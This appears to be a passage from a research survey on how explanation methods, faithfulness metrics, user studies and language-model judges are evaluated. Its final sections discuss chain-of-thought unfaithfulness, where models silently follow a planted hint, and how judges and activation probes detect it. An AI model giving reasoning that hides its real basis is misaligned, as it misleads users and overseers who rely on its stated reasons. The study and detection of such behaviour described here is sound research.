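Even with realistic replacements, a test is of little use if its results depend on arbitrary details. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined this problem with methods from psychological testing. They distinguish reliability (giving consistent results) from validity (measuring the right thing). *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of their checks, notes that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

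Tomsett and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs and compared four explanation methods. They also included an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network and so cannot explain it. When they replaced pixels in order of importance, Gradient × Input performed best if the replacement was the average colour, but SHAP performed best if it was random colours.

Tomsett and colleagues then removed the least important pixels first. If an explanation is good, this should change the output as little as possible. The ranking of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. They explain that an edge detector gives low importance to large areas of one colour, such as a clear sky, and that replacing these areas with the average colour removes little information.

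The ranking of methods also varied from image to image. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the highest agreement between images was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. An average over many images is therefore a poor guide to which explanation to trust for a new image.

Another of their results suggests a reason. For SHAP, the scores from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. Because a high score is good in the first test and bad in the second, the tests tended to disagree about which images had good explanations. The predictions that degraded most when the most important pixels were removed also tended to degrade most when the least important ones were removed. Much of the score may therefore reflect how fragile the network's prediction is for each image, regardless of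 the explanation.

Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one dataset and warn against generalising from their figures. They recommend repeating the checks for each new model.

### Reliability checks for uncertainty attributions

Schiller and colleagues checked their own measures this way. Agreement between methods, the first check in the table, shows whether inputs that score well with one explanation method also score well with another. Consistency of ranking shows whether the methods rank in the same order on different inputs. Both are rank correlations, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

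| Measure | Agreement between methods, Wine Quality | Agreement between methods, MNIST | Consistency of ranking, Wine Quality | Consistency of ranking, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | 0.821 | 0.036 | 0.845 | 0.261 |
| Complexity | 0.279 | 0.656 | 0.766 | 0.553 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.168 | 0.647 | 0.762 | 0.527 |
| RIS | 0.074 | 0.399 | 0.136 | 0.280 |
| RRI | 0.293 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.025 |
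| UCS, rank | 0.064 | 0.410 | 0.862 | 0.847 |

Feature flipping appears reliable on Wine Quality and unreliable on MNIST. Schiller and colleagues suggest that the model has little uncertainty about MNIST digits because they are so simple, so small changes look large in relative terms. The MNIST scores also varied widely between inputs, with a standard deviation about 1.2 times their average. With 500 inputs, the scores of two equally good methods would typically differ by chance by about 0.06 with dropout and 0.04 with dropconnect. The gaps between the best and worst methods were only 0.004 and 0.022, so the test gives no reason to prefer any of them.

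The high agreement on Wine Quality is less reassuring because it includes methods whose rankings were almost random. Schiller and colleagues count each combination of an attribution method with dropout or dropconnect as a separate method, and four of the resulting ten use SHAP or LIME, which produced the near-random rankings. If 0.821 is the average correlation over all pairs of methods, the pairs involving SHAP or LIME must have averaged at least 0.73, because no correlation can exceed 1. Near-random rankings therefore scored well on largely the same inputs as repeatable ones. As with Tomsett and colleagues' images, the score seems to depend more on the input than on the explanation.

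Consistency of ranking is the better check because it concerns differences between methods. But the dropconnect combinations all had lower feature-flipping scores than the dropout ones. If the five dropconnect combinations ranked first on every input and the order within each group were random, the consistency would be 0.76. The reported 0.845 may therefore reflect the two ways of estimating uncertainty more than the attributions.

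Uncertainty conveyance similarity (UCS) had the most consistent rankings on both datasets, but both sides of its comparison use the same attribution method, so it could consistently reward a method for being consistent with itself. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, warn of a similar overlap between some faithfulness tests and the methods they evaluate. For example, LIME works by altering features, so a test that also alters features may favour it.

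### Two measures of one property

RRI and UCS are both meant to measure conveyance, yet they were almost uncorrelated. On Wine Quality, the correlations across inputs ranged from −0.106 to 0.087, and those on MNIST were also close to zero.

Schiller and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different facets of conveyance. RRI tests whether an attribution responds to a feature that should cause uncertainty, while UCS compares the attribution with a calculation based on the network's internals. Their conclusion may be right, but two measures would also be uncorrelated if one or both were invalid. Tomsett and colleagues interpreted their own low correlations more cautiously, concluding that the measures were not necessarily measuring the same thing.

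The scores may also have varied too little to detect a relationship. LRP, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient all averaged close to the maximum on RRI with dropout, and if nearly every input gets the same score, that score cannot correlate strongly with anything. Across methods, the two measures partly agree, because both separate these three methods from SHAP and LIME.

An experimenter could apply Zheng and colleagues' noise test to RRI and UCS by adding known amounts of noise to a good uncertainty attribution and checking whether both scores fall. If only one falls, the other is probably invalid, but if both fall, it becomes more plausible that they measure separate facets.

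### The chance level of relative rank improvement

Random rankings average about −0.65 on RRI, not 0, because falls in rank count for more than rises. If two features swap first and third place, the one that falls scores −2 and the one that rises scores 0.67, for an average of −0.67.

Schiller and colleagues do not give this chance level, but it follows from their formula. The old ranks run from 1 to 11, and a random new rank averages 6 whatever the old rank was. The expected score is therefore

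1 − 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) / 11 = 1 − 6 × 0.2745 ≈ −0.65.

SHAP's near-chance score of −0.50 corresponds to an average new rank of about 5.5, slightly better than the 6 expected from guessing.

LIME's score of −2.01 corresponds to an average new rank of 10.97, which random rankings could not produce. LIME responded strongly to the shift, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its ranking would give a score of about 0.72, as good as that of Integrated Gradients. A developer would therefore have reason to look for a systematic error in LIME's attributions, whereas SHAP's ranking contains little information to recover.

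A ranking that never changes has an RRI of exactly 0, which is better than chance even though the ranking ignores the shift completely. On MNIST, RRI was between −0.14 and −0.44. Random rankings of 25 items would average −0.98, and random rankings of more items would average even lower. The MNIST scores are therefore better than chance, unless many pixels were tied, but worse than the score of a ranking that never changes.

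They also don't show that most of the altered patches fell in the ranking. If three patches rise from fourth place to second and one falls from first to fifth, the average is −0.63. Dividing the change in rank by n − 1, where n is the number of features, would avoid this problem by counting gains and losses equally. Random rankings would then average 0.

### Exact measures that still disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that some disagreements between three measures of faithfulness would remain even with perfect replacements and no random variation. Infidelity compares the attributions with the actual changes in the model's output. Sufficiency is the fall in the output when only the top-ranked features are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are removed, so higher is better.

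In their example, a model has four features and an output of 20. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features are left, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. The table compares three explanations, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness calculated from the top two features of each.

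| Explanation | Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. B is better than C on sufficiency because keeping only B's top two features leaves an output of 7, compared with 6 for C. C is better on comprehensiveness because removing its top two features leaves an output of 1, compared with 5 for B. A is perfect on infidelity because it gives the exact effect of removing each feature separately, but its top two features produce almost no output without the others.

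A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of features does not specify the claim. It could mean that the output depends on these features, or that these features are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want testers to justify their choice of measure by how the explanation will be used.

They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give when refusing credit. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 into 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and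 enquiries.

Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not always better. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so this ranking would leave both out of the notice.

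The relevant measure for an explanation of uncertainty also depends on how the explanation will be used. A doctor deciding which two tests to repeat needs to know which results, if corrected, would remove most of the model's uncertainty, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant measure. A reviewer who will see only two fields of a record needs those fields to account for the uncertainty on their own, which is closer to what sufficiency measures.

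This argument does not justify every disagreement. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, a different method ranked best when the replacement colours were average rather than random, and few users would have a reason to prefer either. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement may be part of an explanation's claim in some settings and only a source of measurement error in others. Comparing a refused loan applicant with someone who only just qualified has a clear purpose. A tester who cannot give a similar reason for a replacement value should try several and report whether the ranking changes.

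## Whether people and language-model judges recognise a correct explanation

Proxy measures can rank the same explanations in different orders. A careful person or a language-model judge (a language model that grades explanations in place of a person) could decide between them. Their grades are useful only if correct explanations reliably score better than incorrect ones.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined two common shortcuts for evaluating explanations of ordinary predictions. One has people predict a system's decisions, as in forward simulation, instead of making real decisions with its help. The other asks people how much they trust or like the system. Neither people's results on the prediction task nor their ratings predicted how well they made real decisions. CLUE's user study also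 used a prediction task. Its participants learned to predict when a model would be uncertain, but they might not have made better decisions about when to rely on it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But participants who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information. A complete view of a model's calculation is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it did not help people catch errors on unusual inputs, which are the inputs that warnings of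 uncertainty or abnormality are about.

### Helpful explanations that mislead

Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, counted how often people found an explanation helpful but drew the wrong conclusion. They showed 32 graduate students and researchers photographs of products, each with a detector's verdict and an explanation. Participants said whether the verdict seemed correct and whether the explanation was helpful, and gave 582 responses in total.

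If a participant found an explanation at least partly helpful, the researchers called it effective when the participant judged the verdict correctly and misleading when they judged it wrongly. They called all other explanations useless, including those that left people unsure about the verdict.

The study compared three systems. AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV explain their verdicts in sentences. CONVAD, the researchers' own system, lists visual features by name, such as "hole" or "visible ink", next to a map of the suspicious area.

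| | CONVAD | Anomaly-OV | AnomalyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 55.6% | 59.2% | 33.2% |
| Rated partly helpful | 28.6% | 22.5% | 22.6% |
| Effective | 73.5% | 60.7% | 33.2% |
| Misleading | 3.1% | 11.7% | 18.4% |

People rated Anomaly-OV's explanations fully helpful slightly more often than CONVAD's, but Anomaly-OV's explanations were misleading nearly four times as often. A study that collected only ratings would have found the two systems about equally good.

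However, the explanations may not have caused this difference. If participants trusted every verdict and found every explanation helpful, the share of misleading explanations would equal the detector's error rate, regardless of the explanations' content. Stropeni and colleagues did not equalise the mix of right and wrong verdicts across systems, so a more accurate detector would mislead fewer people even with identical explanations. The systems also mostly explained different images, and Anomaly-OV did not provide a map.

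The researchers describe a misleading explanation as one that convinced someone to trust a wrong verdict, but their formula for the misleading category also counts people who rejected a correct verdict. A fairer comparison would use the same images and the same share of wrong verdicts for every system, and include a group that sees no explanations. Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment came closer to this design.

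### What preference studies leave out

Many studies never check whether participants reached the right conclusion. In *LogSemFuse*, for example, Jabri, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers and software developers to rate explanations of anomalies in system logs, which are software's records of its own operations. For each of ten anomalies, participants saw one explanation from LogSemFuse and one from a language model working directly from the log. On a five-point scale, LogSemFuse scored 4.13 for overall quality and the language model scored 3.06. LogSemFuse also scored about a point higher for clarity, technical soundness and agreement with the anomaly label.

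In one log of three messages, the system marked a block of data as invalid, deleted it, and received a redundant request to store it. The language model's explanation was that the redundant request might indicate a problem with block management, while LogSemFuse's was that the process that copies blocks between machines had broken down. LogSemFuse's explanation is more specific, but the study did not check whether it was correct. Developers could have preferred it because it sounded like an expert's diagnosis.

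The ratings also cannot show whether the explanations were faithful to the detector. LogSemFuse combines an existing detector's output with three other signals: short patterns of events, rules written with a language model's help, and the language model's assessment of the log. Its explanation can include the reasoning behind that assessment. When Jabri and colleagues removed the assessment, detection performance did not change on BGL, one of the three datasets, and the F1 score fell by at most 0.02 on HDFS, another. The reasoning participants read may therefore have had little influence on many of the alarms. All ten examples were true anomalies, so the study did not test whether the explanations would make false alarms look convincing.

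People's preference for a model's explanations can also reflect how well the model detects anomalies. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny but Trusted*, trained a model, VisAnomReasoner, to find and explain anomalies in time-series plots. In a blinded study, people preferred it to the base model in 92.9% of paired comparisons. But on the test data, the 7-billion-parameter version raised 223 false alarms, compared with 1,784 for the base model of the same size. Raters may have preferred its explanations partly because they more often described real anomalies.

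Zhou and colleagues trained VisAnomReasoner on explanations written by four larger models, which had been given the locations of the true anomalies. They kept the explanations that scored best on a combination of accuracy, clarity and consistency with the plot. The F1 score was 73.94% with training on these explanations, compared with 61.87% with training only on the anomalies' locations. This improvement in detection does not establish that any particular explanation gives the reason for an alarm.

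### When CLUE's two evaluations disagree

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE both with people and on artificial data with known uncertainty, so we can compare the two standards. The results conflict most clearly on COMPAS, where local sensitivity explained aleatoric uncertainty better than CLUE on artificial data, but people predicted the model's uncertainty much less accurately with it than with CLUE.

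Pooling the COMPAS and LSAT questions did not create this disagreement, because it also appears in participants' accuracy on COMPAS alone.

| Test on COMPAS | Local sensitivity | CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, score based on distance (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Artificial data, score based on plausibility (lower is better) | 0.122 | 0.044 |
| Real data, uncertainty removed (higher is better) | 0.265 | 0.014 |
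| Real data, distance to nearest training example (lower is better) | 7.975 | 0.067 |
| Participants' accuracy | 48.89% | 81.11% |

The results on real data suggest why CLUE came first in the user study. Local sensitivity removed about 19 times as much of the network's uncertainty as CLUE, but it did this by producing defendants unlike any in the training data. If the survey used similar examples, participants shown local sensitivity's explanations were trying to learn from very unrealistic defendants. The plausibility score on artificial data, which penalises unrealistic examples, also ranks CLUE first.

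Antorán and colleagues' explanations of the two results are hard to reconcile. They say local sensitivity scored well on artificial data because COMPAS is simple, with two features being enough to predict reoffending, but that it did poorly with people because COMPAS has more features than LSAT (seven against four). Both factors could matter, but the experiments do not separate them.

The user study also left out U-FIDO, which beat CLUE in every comparison on artificial LSAT data. Including it would have tested whether people agree with the known-cause scores when those scores rank CLUE below another method whose examples are also realistic. Only CLUE and local sensitivity appear in both evaluations. The disagreement between the evaluations on COMPAS shows that the choice of standard can change which method does better, but not which standard better predicts what helps people.

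### Checking written explanations against annotations

Language-model judges are cheaper than people and can grade thousands of explanations. *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such judges' grades match experts' grades. Eleven models that can interpret images classified photographed products as defective or not, and described the type and location of any defect. The researchers collected 640 explanations and more than 1,600 expert ratings. Two experts independently rated 440 of the explanations, which covered 40 images from MVTec AD and MVTec LOCO, without knowing which model had written them. One expert rated explanations of images from another dataset, VisA.

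The experts rated the explanations for accuracy and some of them for completeness as well. Leaving out a detail lowers only the completeness rating. Wang and colleagues call accuracy "faithfulness", but this report calls it factual accuracy because they compare the explanation with the image's annotations, not with the reasons for the model's verdict.

Their own evaluator, AnomalyJev, works in two steps. A small language model reads only the explanation and records the claims in it by choosing from fixed lists: whether there is a defect, what type it is, and which of nine regions of the image it is in. A program then compares these claims with the annotations.

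For a defective image, a wrong verdict scores 0 on both measures. If the verdict is right, accuracy is 1 with no wrong details, 0.5 with one and 0.25 with two. Completeness starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.25 each for the correct type and location. For a hazelnut with a crack at the top left, the scores would be:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no defect." | 0 | 0 |
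| "There is a defect." | 1 | 0.5 |
| "There is a defect at the top left." | 1 | 0.75 |
| "There is a crack at the top left." | 1 | 1 |
| "There is a hole at the top left." | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "There is a hole at the bottom right." | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The next table shows how well various evaluators agreed with one of the experts, as rank correlations. Results for the other expert were similar.

| Evaluator | What it receives besides the explanation | Accuracy | Completeness |
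|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, a word-overlap score | Reference text | 0.205 | 0.124 |
| ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score | Reference text | 0.314 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge | Image only | 0.524 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B as a judge | Image with the defect marked, and its type | 0.864 | 0.741 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge | Image with the defect marked, and its type | 0.967 | 0.884 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge | Image with the defect marked, and its type | 0.967 | 0.914 |
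| Claims extracted by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Annotations | 0.942 | 0.883 |
| AnomalyJev | Annotations | 0.940 | 0.890 |

Word overlap did badly because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the correct one. "There is a scratch at the top left" and "There is a scratch at the bottom right" share six of their eight words, but they can't both be true of an image with a single scratch. A correct answer in different words could get a much lower score.

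The judges did far better, but they already had the correct answer. The table includes Gemini 3.5 Flash in two set-ups. When it judged explanations with only the image and a one-line instruction, its scores for accuracy had a correlation of 0.524 with the expert's. When it only extracted the claims and a program compared them with the annotations, the correlation was 0.942. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, and a stronger model might need the answer less. Still, the high correlations mostly show that a language model can compare an explanation with a correct answer, which a factory doesn't have when a new alarm goes off.

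Judges that aren't given the correct answer may also be influenced by style. Wang and colleagues cite work on industrial video by Yuan and colleagues (2026), in which GPT-4o, as judge, rewarded fluent but factually wrong explanations. Vague grading criteria also reduced agreement with an expert, even when the judge had the correct answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated overall quality instead of following the experts' instructions, its correlation with the first expert's accuracy ratings fell from 0.967 to 0.911.

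AnomalyJev's main advantage is cost. Grading 1,000 explanations costs about $0.06, compared with $8.85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How much the verdict contributes

The high correlations also depend on how the experts graded. Both had co-written the paper, and they followed a table that assigned a rating according to whether the verdict, type and location were right. AnomalyJev checks the same three facts. The two experts' accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.984, so the instructions left little to individual judgement. AnomalyJev's score shows that software can apply these instructions, but not that an inspector would choose the same explanations.

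An evaluator can also agree closely with the experts by checking little more than an explanation's verdict. Explanations with the wrong verdict always got the lowest rating, and the verdict alone decided the rating for the half of the 440 explanations that were about products without defects. Wang and colleagues tested a version of AnomalyJev that checked only the verdict, and its correlation with the experts on accuracy was 0.871, about as high as Qwen3-VL-30B's. Checking the defect's type and location as well raised the correlation to 0.940.

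AnomalyJev's correlation with the experts on accuracy was lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, especially for structural defects such as scratches (0.715 compared with 0.842). For logical anomalies, such as missing parts, the correlations were 0.845 and 0.877, respectively. AnomalyJev is less reliable for testing explanations, as opposed to verdicts, than its overall figure suggests.

Whether the model's verdict was correct may also explain part of the difference between systems in the studies of CONVAD and VisAnomReasoner. In all three cases, an explanation can score well because the model was right about the product or the time series. Comparing explanations separately for correct and wrong verdicts would show how much the explanation itself contributes.

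### Vague answers

Accuracy ratings also fail to penalise vague explanations. "There is a defect" gets full marks for accuracy if the product is defective, although it tells the inspector nothing beyond the verdict. Training a model to maximise accuracy alone would therefore reward it for saying as little as possible. Among explanations of defective products with correct verdicts, the experts' ratings for accuracy and completeness had a correlation of only 0.67. Wang and colleagues attribute this mostly to explanations that were accurate but vague, and to those that mixed right and wrong details.

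For example, AnomalyGPT ranked first for accuracy across all 11,586 automatically graded explanations, largely because its standard phrases rarely contained details that AnomalyJev could find wrong. It also often stated how many anomalies there were, which AnomalyJev does not check. On the smaller set with human ratings, AnomalyJev ranked AnomalyGPT second of the 11 models for accuracy, while both experts ranked it fifth. In Stropeni and colleagues' user study, AnomalyGPT had the most unhelpful and the most misleading explanations of the three systems.

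Completeness reduces this problem but does not remove it. AnomalyJev counts a location as correct if any region named in the explanation overlaps the defect, so an explanation that names all nine regions always gets the location right, unless the defect is so large that the program gives no credit for location. The experts' instructions were stricter, since a phrase like "throughout the whole object" counted as pointing to nothing specific.

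Location was also difficult to grade on VisA, where explanations often give a position relative to part of the object rather than to the image. AnomalyJev cannot convert "near the connector" into a region because it does not receive the image. Its accuracy scores on VisA had a correlation of 0.871 with the expert's, compared with about 0.93 for the two strongest judges, which had access to the image.

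### True descriptions and real reasons

None of these grades depends on why a model flagged an image. AnomalyJev receives the explanation but no information about the detector, so two detectors that flagged an image for different reasons but gave the same explanation would get the same score. For the contaminated bottle in Kauffmann and colleagues' study of Clever Hans effects, the sentence "There is contamination at the centre" would get full marks for accuracy and completeness, although the autoencoder's anomaly score came from details near the edge.

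The same is true of human experts who can see the annotations while they grade. In the three-sensor example, they would give top marks to "vibration" and mark down "temperature", even though "temperature" is the faithful answer.

The opposite mismatch can occur in CONVAD, which estimates how strongly each named feature is present and calculates an anomaly score from those estimates, each multiplied by a learned weight. If the estimate for "hole" is too high, the explanation may list a hole that isn't there. The explanation is still faithful, because the overestimate did raise the score.

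Even this faithfulness has limits, because CONVAD has a second branch that compares visual patterns and can raise an alarm by itself. The branch with named features decided the final verdict in about 88–91% of cases. In the others, the list of named features does not explain the verdict. Stropeni and colleagues accepted weaker detection to keep the explanations relevant. In one set of experiments, combining the branches differently raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91 but reduced agreement between the final verdict and the named features from 87% to 77%.

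A tester could use a detector with a known flaw to check whether a judge recognises a faithful explanation. Suppose changing the background removes an alarm, but repairing a visible scratch does not. The judge would then choose between "scratch" and "background" as explanations of the alarm. A judge that saw only the image would have good reason to choose "scratch". To choose "background", it would need the results of these edits, and a program could check the explanation against those results without a judge.

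### Testing whether written reasons are faithful

Some tests of written explanations use the model's behaviour. One of them, Entropy-CCT, inserts random words into the input of the fact-checking CLUE. Sun and colleagues report the correlation between the change in the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A correlation of zero means that explanations mention influential words no more often than others.

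They compared ordinary prompting with two versions of their system. One version tells the model which agreeing or conflicting passages to discuss. The other also steers the model's attention towards those passages as it writes. The table shows the results on two fact-checking datasets for Qwen2.5-14B, the model whose explanations they used in the human study.

| Method | HealthVer | DRUID |
|---|---|---|
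| Ordinary prompting | −0.028 | −0.080 |
| CLUE with selected passages | 0.006 | 0.089 |
| CLUE with selected passages and adjusted attention | 0.033 | 0.102 |

The order was the same for two other language models. The correlation was negative for ordinary prompting in all six combinations of model and dataset, so its explanations tended to mention words with little influence. Adjusting the model's attention gave the best result in all six.

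Human raters did not clearly notice these differences, and they slightly preferred the version without adjusted attention for overall quality. Sun and colleagues suggest that adjusting the model's attention makes explanations more faithful but less natural when the selected passages are fragments. Alternatively, the raters may have been unable to judge faithfulness, because they saw only the text and not how the model's uncertainty changed.

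The automatic results are also modest. The best correlation in the table is 0.102, so the change in uncertainty accounts for only about 1% of the variation in whether an explanation mentions a word. Because the test combines many altered inputs into a single correlation, it can compare methods but cannot confirm that a particular explanation is faithful. It also measures mentions of inserted words, although the explanations are supposed to describe conflicts between passages. A model could therefore learn to mention odd adjectives without getting better at explaining those conflicts.

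### When a test of reasoning points the wrong way

Another approach is to remove parts of the explanation itself. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) examined this method on reasoning traces, the steps a language model writes before its answer. The test deletes one step at a time and measures how much the answer's probability changes. A large average change is supposed to show that the answer depended on the written reasoning.

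The researchers compared the test with human annotations from an existing benchmark, FaithCoT-Bench, which label each trace as faithful or unfaithful. The test had an AUROC of 0.349, meaning a randomly chosen faithful trace scored higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

For example, suppose a shop has three boxes of 20 pens and sells 12 pens, and a model is asked how many are left. A model that solves the problem writes "3 × 20 = 60" and "60 − 12 = 48". If the tester deletes either step, the model can work out the missing number again, so the probability of its answer might fall by only 3 percentage points on average. Another model picks 52 first, then writes "60 − 8 = 52" to justify it. Without that step, the model might work out the correct answer, and the probability of 52 might fall by 70 percentage points. The test would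 rate the second trace as far more faithful.

Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the test measures how closely the answer is tied to the text, not whether the text shows how the model reached the answer. Redundant features cause the same problem when testers remove them one at a time.

Errors in the annotations could explain part of the disagreement, because the annotators could not see what had produced an answer either, and the researchers think the annotators probably knew whether it was correct. The researchers therefore also created cases with a known cause. They took problems that a model had answered wrongly, asked them again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B", and kept the traces in which the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. On these traces, the step-removal test again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B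 and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

This is useful confirmation, but the cause is less certain than in most planted-fault tests. When the researchers repeated the problems without a hint, the models answered 59% of them correctly, so many of the switches might have happened anyway. The faithful comparison traces also came from problems that the models could already solve, which made their answers more likely to stay the same when a step was deleted.

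### How a language-model judge compares

Angdembay and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the traces were faithful, without showing it the correct answers. Its AUROC was 0.782, better than any of the automatic tests. Part of this success again came from the link between faithfulness and correctness. Annotators had marked 233 of the 514 traces with wrong answers as unfaithful (45%), but only 107 of the 789 with correct answers (14%). A judge that knew the correct answers and called every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful would have had an AUROC of 0.703.

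Separating the traces by whether the answer was correct removes this advantage. The judge's AUROC was then 0.830 for correct answers and 0.679 for wrong ones. It could still tell the difference, but less reliably for wrong answers, where a user would most need to know the cause of the error. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and a stronger judge might do better.

A judge who reads only the text may miss signs of unfaithfulness that the model's internal activity contains. The researchers trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal activity to separate honest mistakes from unfaithful ones, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.67 on new traces. Its scores had almost no correlation with the judge's (0.05), and combining the two gave a small but statistically significant improvement over the judge alone. This evidence comes from only 144 traces and one model.

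A judge that is excellent at detecting unfaithful explanations written on instruction could still miss those that a model produces without being told to. The easiest way to create unfaithful explanations for training or testing judges is to give a model the answer and instruct it to write a justification. In the experiments, classifiers trained on the internal activity behind such traces recognised new traces of the same kind well, but did no better than chance on the traces that annotators had marked as unfaithful. Classifiers trained on traces produced with hints did somewhat better for Llama, with an average AUROC of 0.616 on its wrong answers. For Qwen, hints on logic problems helped, but hints on mathematics problems did not.
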